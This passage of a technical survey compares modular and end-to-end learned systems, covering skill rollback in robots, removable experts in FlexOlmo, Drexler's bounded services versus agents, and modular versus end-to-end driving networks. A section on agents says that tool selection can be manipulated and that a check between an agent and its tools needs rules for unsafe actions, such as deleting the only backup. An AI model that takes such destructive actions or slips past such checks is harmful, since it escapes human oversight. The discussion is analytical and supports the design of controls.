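- Rollback: accept everything, but restore the previous version if reward falls more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds.

The task was to insert a peg into a hole with two simulated arms. For each policy, the researchers did four runs and damaged three new versions in each run by adding random noise to their weights, for a total of 12 versions.

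| Policy | Damaged versions put into use | Average drop in reward | Effect on undamaged versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 12 of 12 | 14.5% | All accepted |
| Admission test | 0 of 12 | None | 22.5% rejected |
| Rollback | 12 of 12, of which 9 reversed | 17.6% | None reversed |

The admission test rejected every damaged version, but this is weak evidence that it works, because the researchers chose damage severe enough to fail it. The damaged versions lost between 16% and 36% of their reward, and the limit was 10%. The results for undamaged versions are more informative. The test rejected none of them in two runs, but 40% and 50% in the others. The researchers don't count all these rejections as mistakes, because ordinary training can also go wrong and some of those versions may have been worse. The test also needed 60 extra attempts per round, which would take much longer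 on a real robot than in a simulator.

Rollback missed three damaged versions, all in the same run, because their reward fell by only 6% to 13%, which was within the limit. In a separate test with weaker noise, it never triggered at up to 40% of the original strength, again because the losses were within the limit. At 70%, it triggered for damaged versions from only two of the four runs. Small losses can also accumulate under the admission test. If five versions in a row are each 10% worse than the one before, all five pass, and reward falls to 59% of its original level (0.9⁵). Engineers could prevent this by also comparing each new version with a much older one.

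A single network can have version numbers, admission tests and rollback too. With separate skills, people can also restore an old door-opening skill while keeping an improved docking skill. Qin and colleagues did not test this, because they damaged all the modules at once. BAR provides better evidence, since replacing its code expert hardly changed its scores in the other domains.

Qin and colleagues also left unchanged the part of the system that picks skills. If the robot starts behaving differently, engineers can then check the log to see which skill version was running. The log doesn't prove that the new version caused the change, because the surroundings may have changed too. For the same reason, an earlier version that worked may not work when engineers restore it.

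### Withdrawing an expert and its data

Suppose a newspaper lets a developer train a language model on its archive and later withdraws permission. In a single network, training on the archive has changed weights that every task uses, so the sure way to remove its influence is to retrain without it.

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) designed *FlexOlmo*, a model that avoids this. Each data owner starts from the same public model of 7 billion parameters. The owner copies the model's feed-forward blocks to make a new expert, and trains it on private data alongside the frozen original. The owner also trains a list of numbers that the router compares with each token to decide whether to use the expert. The owner gives the developer the expert and its list, but never the data. To withdraw the data, the developer deletes the expert and its list.

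The researchers trained seven such experts on stand-ins for private data, such as news, code and Reddit posts. The table compares the public model, each subject's expert on its own, and the combined model.

| Test | Public model | Matching expert alone | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 8.2 | 53.1 | 48.5 |
| Code | 1.1 | 21.0 | 17.2 |
| Writing news | 76.0 | 77.7 | 80.7 |
| Writing poems | 47.8 | 67.5 | 62.2 |
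| Average of all tests | 42.4 | 41.8 at best | 52.4 |

When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news but performed about the same on unrelated tasks. Adding all the private experts to the public model raises its news-writing score only from 76.0 to 80.7, because the public model already writes news fairly well without any news articles in its training data.

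Removable experts have to be trained alongside the frozen public expert. When owners trained theirs without it, the experts diverged, and a smaller version's average score fell from 44.4 to 38.8. An ordinary mixture of experts trained on the smaller version's combined data scored 46.3 with the same amount of computation as FlexOlmo, which scored 47.8. With twice as much computation, it could use all the data and scored 51.5. Some of its 3.7-point lead over FlexOlmo may come from combining the data, and some from the extra computation.

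### What remains after removal

Removing an expert from FlexOlmo also removes the influence of its private data, because that data never changes the layers that the experts share. Running only four of the eight experts on each token would not achieve this by itself. EMO can run well on a small subset of its experts, but the experts and the shared layers were trained together, so deleting some experts leaves the influence of their data in the shared layers.

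BAR has a similar problem, even though its experts were trained separately, because some of them could learn their skills only if shared layers were changed too. Deleting BAR's maths expert would leave those changes in place. Developers may therefore have to choose between teaching an expert certain skills and being able to remove everything it learned.

Even FlexOlmo has an optional step that can leave an indirect trace of an owner's private data in the router. After assembling the experts, the developer can tune the router on public documents that resemble each owner's data. The private text is used only to select those documents. If an owner leaves, the developer would have to repeat the tuning without the documents selected for that owner, or skip the step. Skipping it lowers the average score from 52.4 to 51.3.

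Removing an expert also doesn't undo any leaks of its training data that happened while it was in use. Shi and colleagues tried to extract 10,000 documents from the maths data by giving models the start of each one. They recovered 0.1% of the documents from a public model that had never trained on them, 1.6% from the maths expert alone and 0.7% from FlexOlmo with that expert installed. They recommend that owners of sensitive data train with differential privacy, which mathematically limits what a model can reveal about its training data.

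Removing an expert withdraws its data but may not remove the ability it was trained for. The maths expert alone scores 15.8 on code, close to the combined model's 17.2, while the public model scores 1.1. If the owner of the code collection left, the maths expert might supply much of the missing ability. This would not matter to an owner who only wanted to withdraw the data, but a developer who deleted an expert because its ability was dangerous would have to test the remaining model for that ability and check whether a little further training brings it back.

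### Bounded services or an agent that chooses its own steps

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about future technology, proposed modular control on a larger scale. He argued that people could get all the benefits of a very capable general AI from a collection of services, each with a limited task, such as translating a document or designing a part. Developers already automate research, including AI research, one task at a time. If that process could produce a new service for any task on request, the collection would be general, although no single system in it would need broad goals.

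In this design, people can keep control by limiting the information, time and resources each service gets, and by using independent services to check one another's work. They can also replace a service without rebuilding the rest. Drexler did not rule out agents, but thought they too could do limited tasks as services.

The main reply is that competition favours systems that choose their own steps. Gwern Branwen had already made this case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). An agent doesn't have to wait for a person, and it can learn better if it chooses which information to gather and which calculations to run. If a job has 50 steps of 10 seconds each, an agent can finish it in just over 8 minutes. If a person spends two minutes approving each step, the job takes about 108 minutes, and a company that works this way may lose customers to one that doesn't.

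Drexler's proposal allows a person to approve an overall plan and leave the details to the services, instead of approving every step. If the plan has five stages with one approval each, the job takes about 18 minutes. But the fewer decisions the person makes, the more the system filling in the details resembles an agent.

Current agent systems support parts of both arguments. As Drexler expected, much of their usefulness comes from separate tools and services, such as search engines, programs that run tests, and cheaper models for easier requests. Most agents also do a limited task and then stop. But one general language model usually chooses the steps, as the reply predicts. That model may ignore the right skill file, as some models often did in Han and colleagues' tests. The developers of DeepSeek V4 also merged their specialists into a single network instead of offering them as separate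 services.

Having many replaceable tools therefore gives people less control over an agent than it may seem to, because the agent decides how to combine them. Someone can also manipulate which tools the agent selects, so an agent limited to approved tools may still act in ways nobody approved. Developers can put a check between the agent and its tools, much like a shield, but they need a rule for which actions are unsafe. That rule is a distance for a braking vehicle, but it is harder to write for an agent that manages a customer database. Deleting a table is recoverable if there is a backup, and deleting the only backup may look harmless until someone needs to restore the data.

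## When does a single end-to-end network do better?

The boundaries that let people overrule or replace a component also limit the information it can pass to the next. Suppose the delivery robot has a vision component that reports each door to the arbiter as a type, a position and a state, such as "hinged, two metres ahead, closed". The camera image of a sliding door shows a rail along the top, but the report has no field for a rail, so the arbiter can't use it. A single network that turns images into movements could learn that doors with rails slide.

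End-to-end training also adjusts every part to improve the final result. Engineers who train a vision component separately need some other target, such as the share of objects it finds. Suppose one detector finds 95% of all objects but only 80% of those in the robot's path, while another finds 90% of all objects and 99% of those in its path. The first scores higher but causes more collisions. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) criticizes the detectors in automated cars for this reason, because the detectors learn to treat all object types and locations as equally important.

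A single network can also use what it learns from one task in others. All the robot's skills depend on judging distances, and separate networks each have to learn this from their own data. In language models, full retraining scored slightly higher than BAR's separately trained experts.

### Sutton's "bitter lesson"

Sutton (2019), one of the researchers who defined options, later argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that use growing computing power do better in the long run than methods that build in human knowledge. The chess program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search rather than human understanding of chess. About 20 years later, search and learning from self-play succeeded in Go. General methods also won out in speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, built-in knowledge helped at first, but progress levelled off and the knowledge eventually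 held back further improvement.

This warning applies to parts that people choose, such as separate skills for corridors, doors and docking. It doesn't imply that a network must use all its weights on every input. A router can learn how to divide the work among experts, and developers can add experts as computing power grows. Most mixture-of-experts language models select experts at run time but train end to end, so they fit Sutton's advice. He also accepts some built-in structure, noting that modern vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same small filter across an image.

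The routing experiments by Falke and colleagues partly support him, because learned routing beat assigning every token by language. But combining the two methods worked best, so human knowledge was still useful in that small model.

The lesson also concerns the long run, and Sutton gives no dates. He grants that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, which may be all that matters to engineers who need a working robot this year. His examples from games are unusually favourable to learning, because a Go program can play as many practice games as its computers allow, whereas a real robot practises slowly and can break things.

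### When joint training fails

*Limits of End-to-End Learning* (Glasmachers, 2017) argued that training all the parts of a system together wastes the knowledge that engineers used to divide it into those parts. Early in training, the correction each part receives depends on all the others, so it is nearly meaningless while none of them works.

He tested this with a chain of tiny networks. Each receives a number from 1 to 10, passes it through a layer of only four units, and has to output the same number. A single network learns this easily, but the training needed grew about tenfold with each network he added. With five in the chain, eight of ten runs had not succeeded after a billion corrections.

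Glasmachers then attached the same small networks to a network that recognises handwritten digits, which is about 99.3% accurate on its own. With one small network attached, accuracy was still nearly 99%. With two, only three of ten runs learned to recognise all the digits, and with four, none learned anything.

Another test resembles the problem of learning skills and an arbiter together. A simulated robot plans five moves at a time, using one part that predicts the result of each move and another that picks the moves. The picker needs good predictions, but the predictor learns only about the places the picker's moves lead to. When Glasmachers trained them together, the robot learned to reach its goal in 47 of 100 runs. In the other 53, it learned only to turn on the spot, which avoids penalties. Training the predictor on random moves and then training the picker worked without trouble.

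Glasmachers calls his problems "somewhat contrived" and says that his central claim remains unproven. Spector and Zacksenhouse still cite his result in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Skills Using Compliant Movement Primitives* (2020) as a reason to separate vision from movement control in a robot that inserts pegs into holes, although they say the choice needs more research. Pore and Aragon-Camarasa reported much faster learning with separate skills, which also fits his argument, but people had chosen and partly programmed those skills.

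Later work has weakened Glasmachers' conclusion. His chained networks pass every signal through a narrow layer at each step, while most deep networks now have shortcut connections that carry signals around their layers. *ForeDrive* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) trains three parts of a driving system together in a single stage: an image encoder, which turns the camera image into lists of numbers, a predictor of the next four seconds, and a planner. Three training runs with different random numbers ended within 0.2 points of each other on a 100-point scale, whereas more than half of Glasmachers' runs failed.

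But ForeDrive gives the training a lot of help. The encoder was first trained on other images, and the predictor has its own training target. Planning errors can change the encoder but not the predictor, because ForeDrive argues that the predictor would otherwise adapt to the planner and become worse at forecasting. Glasmachers had called for training that respects the division into parts, and this is one way to do that inside a single network.

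### From a driving pipeline to a driving network

Engineers have built automated cars in both ways. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, describes the traditional pipeline:

1. Sensing collects data from cameras, radar and laser scanners.
2. Perception finds lanes, vehicles, people and traffic lights.
3. Prediction estimates how the other road users will move.
4. Planning chooses a safe path.
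5. Control turns the path into steering, acceleration and braking.

All five stages run all the time, so there is no library of skills and no arbiter. Evidence from driving therefore helps compare separate training with joint training, but it doesn't show whether switching among skills at run time is a good idea.

Engineers can test each stage of a pipeline and trace a mistake to its source. They may also be able to adapt the car by changing one stage. *Driving Policy Transfer via Modularity and Abstraction* (2018) proposes adjusting only the perception stage for different weather or a new country. But mistakes in one stage carry over to the stages after it. If the perception stage classifies a red light as green, the planner won't stop for it.

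End-to-end driving is also an old idea. ALVINN, which dates from 1989, had a single hidden layer of 29 units and took camera and laser images as input. Rosenblatt used it as one of the voters in DAMN, so a network trained end to end can itself be a component of a larger system.

A more recent network, UniAD (2023), has separate parts for perception, prediction and planning but trains them to improve the final plan. According to *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024), the parts exchange learned lists of numbers, which can hold more information about a scene than a box drawn around each object. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that such systems still have structure but count as end-to-end because their training centres on how the car ultimately drives.

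UniAD's developers tested it only in open loop, where a program compares the planned path with a recording of a human driver, so the network's mistakes never affect its later input. In a closed-loop test, the network drives in a simulator and has to deal with the results of its own mistakes. The two kinds of test can give very different results. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2026) lists a closed-loop success rate of only 16.4% for UniAD on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short simulated routes.

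*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) describes UAD, a network that omits UniAD's hand-designed sub-tasks. In an open-loop test, its planned paths collided within three seconds in 0.43% of cases, compared with 0.71% for UniAD. This fits Sutton's argument, although an open-loop test doesn't measure how well either network would drive.

### How much does joint training add?

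*DA-WAM* (2026) reports a controlled comparison in which the same network is trained twice for each of four versions of an image encoder, once with planning errors adjusting every part and once with the encoder frozen. NAVSIM scores each four-second driving plan out of 100 for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, making progress and driving comfortably. Other traffic replays a recording, so this is not a full closed-loop test.

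| Image encoder | All parts trained | Encoder frozen | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 87.0 | 85.1 | 1.9 |
| ViT-L | 88.1 | 85.5 | 2.6 |
| ViT-g | 87.1 | 84.7 | 2.4 |
| ViT-G | 87.9 | 81.5 | 6.4 |

Joint training scored higher in every comparison. Each score comes from a single run, but the differences are far larger than the 0.2-point spread across ForeDrive's three runs on the same test. The largest difference is the least reliable, because the frozen ViT-G processed twice as many examples per training step as the other networks.

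In *ReDrive* (2026), most of the gain from end-to-end training stayed in the encoder. A new planner scored 86.7 with a frozen encoder that had never trained on planning. Training an encoder and planner together, along with a part that predicts the future, raised the score to 90.4. The researchers then froze that encoder and replaced its planner with one trained from scratch, which scored 90.2, keeping 3.5 of the 3.7 points gained. So end-to-end training can produce a component that developers can reuse with a different planner, much as they would one trained separately.

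The gain from joint training may disappear when conditions change. *The Constant Eye* (2026) tests another encoder, both jointly trained and frozen. Joint training did marginally better on the standard test, but substantially worse when the appearance of the scenes changed. With a frozen encoder, the score fell only from 86.4 to 84.5. The researchers suggest that joint training makes the encoder depend on textures and other peculiarities of the training images.

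A good enough encoder may not need joint training. *FROST-Drive* (2026) used the frozen encoder from a vision-language model with 72 billion parameters and finished in the top three of a driving challenge run by Waymo.

These studies test whether planning errors should change the encoder, but none includes a traditional pipeline with hand-designed interfaces. *UniTeD* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) seems to come closer, with NAVSIM scores of 86.7 for "separate" perception and planning and 89.5 for a unified design. But it also counts UniAD as separate, although UniAD's parts train together, so the comparison is about how freely the parts exchange information. The five sub-scores for the separate version are also identical to those listed for another team's system, Hydra-MDP++, so the result needs an independent repeat.

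An older study, *Learning a Decision Module by Imitating Driver's Control Behaviors* (2019), compared a modular driver with an end-to-end one, and the modular driver did better. Its learned decision module passed choices to a separate planner that followed the geometry of the road. The modular driver trained in 15 hours, compared with 31 for the end-to-end network, and steered more smoothly. On one narrow, sharp turn, the end-to-end network crossed the lane line. These tests used a simulated town with no traffic, so they provide little evidence about driving on busy streets.

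### Can a network receive too much information?

Holtz and colleagues found that passing more information to the planner can make driving worse. Their network turns six camera images into a grid of features that represents the scene from above, then passes this grid to the planner. They made the grid smaller by cutting off its left and right edges and then merging neighbouring cells.

| Grid | Cells | Success on Bench2Drive | Average distance from recorded path |
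|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 100 | 10,000 | 36.4% | 1.45 m |
| 100 × 60 | 6,000 | 42.0% | 1.53 m |
| 50 × 30 | 1,500 | 48.2% | 1.43 m |
| 25 × 15 | 375 | 57.4% | 1.43 m |
| 20 × 12 | 240 | 40.9% | 1.73 m |

With the full grid, the planner paid attention to distant and irrelevant places. Holtz and colleagues think it had memorised landmarks from the training routes. Merging cells made memorising harder, but merging too many removed details the planner needed. The open-loop measure in the last column hardly changed between the first and fourth rows, although the success rate rose by 21 percentage points.

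This weakens the argument that a single network does better because no information is lost between its parts. It doesn't support hand-designed interfaces either, because the researchers chose only the grid's size, and training determined its contents. They also froze the vision part in these runs, so the table shows the effect of the connection's width, not of joint training. The effect was smaller on NAVSIM's real recordings, where merging cells added 1.0 point and cutting off the edges added 0.7.

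As Sutton would expect, adding training scenarios raised the same network's success rate, from 55.3% to 72.7%, and the network learned to make way for emergency vehicles approaching from behind. But a planner that outputs a single best path improved more slowly after about 8,000 scenes, while one that can represent several possible paths kept improving at the same rate up to the largest dataset.

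Those networks trained on all their data together, and updating a network in stages is harder. *ContinualDrive* (2026) updated two learned planners on one group of driving situations after another. Of 96 final closed-loop results, only ten were higher than before the updates, and 38 were clearly lower. All ten came from one planner, which used replay or one other method. So a carmaker that often adds new cities can't assume that further training will leave the car's existing driving intact.

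### Why crash statistics don't settle the question

Waymo and Tesla both publish crash figures, but these can't show which architecture is safer because the two fleets also differ in their sensors, maps, roads and weather, and in whether a person is ready to take over.

A difference in which roads two fleets drive on can be enough to reverse a comparison of their crash rates. In a hypothetical example, fleet A uses a pipeline, fleet B uses an end-to-end network, and B has 10% fewer crashes than A on each kind of road.

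| | Crashes per million miles in cities | Crashes per million miles on motorways | Share of miles in cities | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet A | 4.0 | 1.0 | 20% | 1.60 |
| Fleet B | 3.6 | 0.9 | 80% | 3.06 |

Fleet B has nearly twice as many crashes per mile, although it is safer everywhere. Analysts can correct for the type of road if the companies publish enough detail, but it is harder to correct for a human driver who prevents some crashes. The companies also update their software often, so a figure for a whole year covers several versions.

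A fair test would run both designs in identical cars on the same routes. *AutoE2E* (2026) reports that the open-source Autoware project and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology plan to run an end-to-end network in a test car on German city streets. Such a car could also run a traditional pipeline for comparison. But crashes happen only about three times per million miles, so each design would have to drive some 270 million miles before a 10% difference in their crash rates stood out clearly from chance. Researchers therefore have to rely mainly on simulators and on more frequent events, such as hard braking.

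### Changing the input instead of the weights

A network's output depends on its input as well as its weights, so changing the input can change what the network does without retraining. For example, if a user shows a language model three customer messages labelled "urgent" or "not urgent", followed by an unlabelled one, the model will usually label the fourth using the same categories. Similarly, if the floor is slippery, the delivery robot's engineers might only have to add "drive slowly" to its instructions, as long as its network accepts text and has learned to drive at different speeds.

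Written skill files work this way, but even GPT-5.5 only partly followed them, and IBM's small model needed a trained adapter for a job it could hardly do from a prompt. Instructions are most useful when the model already has the skills and only needs to be told which to use.

Many driving networks receive a simpler kind of instruction, a command such as "turn left", along with the camera images, so one set of weights can follow any route. *Lao Siji* (2026) describes a test of the driving network from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. This network has no input for a route, so the test supplied each command through an existing input that signals a wish to turn, without changing the weights.

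A network may still fail to act on its inputs. The version that Holtz and colleagues trained on the most data sometimes failed to change lanes when commanded and took the wrong exit. They suggest replacing the commands with points on the road to aim for, but this would require locating the car more precisely on the map.

Removing part of the input can also help. When Holtz and colleagues hid the edges of the grid only during testing, success rose from 36.4% to 41.4%. Retraining with the edges hidden raised it only slightly further, to 42.0%. However, hiding input can't give a network an ability it lacks. The version with less training data could not make way for emergency vehicles, and it had no input for instructions on how to do so.

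Adaptation through the input therefore does the most to reduce the advantage of switching when a stored skill already fits. In that case, a single network may need only a new instruction, while a modular system needs its arbiter to choose another skill.

### General planners with narrower components

Many systems, such as Gemini Robotics 1.5 and language models with tools, now combine a general network with narrower components. The narrower component is often itself a large network trained end to end.

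Driving researchers divide their systems differently. *PerceptDrive* (2026) trains a vision-language model to supply information about the shape, meaning and movement of a scene, then freezes it and trains a planner to use that information. *Lao Siji* adds rules that apply while an end-to-end network drives. It chose those rules using the same simulated scenes on which it reports results, so its scores probably overstate how well the combination would do elsewhere.

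These hybrids leave open what one model should pass to the other and whether the two should be trained together. When one model instructs another in words, people can read the instructions, but words convey limited detail. "Open the drawer" doesn't specify how hard to pull. If the drawer sticks, the planner can try another instruction, but the failure changes neither model's weights unless developers train on it later.

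Training both parts together could correct this, but the messages between them might stop meaning what people think they mean. ReDrive trains the parts together and then freezes one, which prevents further changes to that part, but people still can't interpret the numbers it passes on. Developers can also remove the boundary afterwards, as DeepSeek V4's developers did when they merged their specialists into one network.
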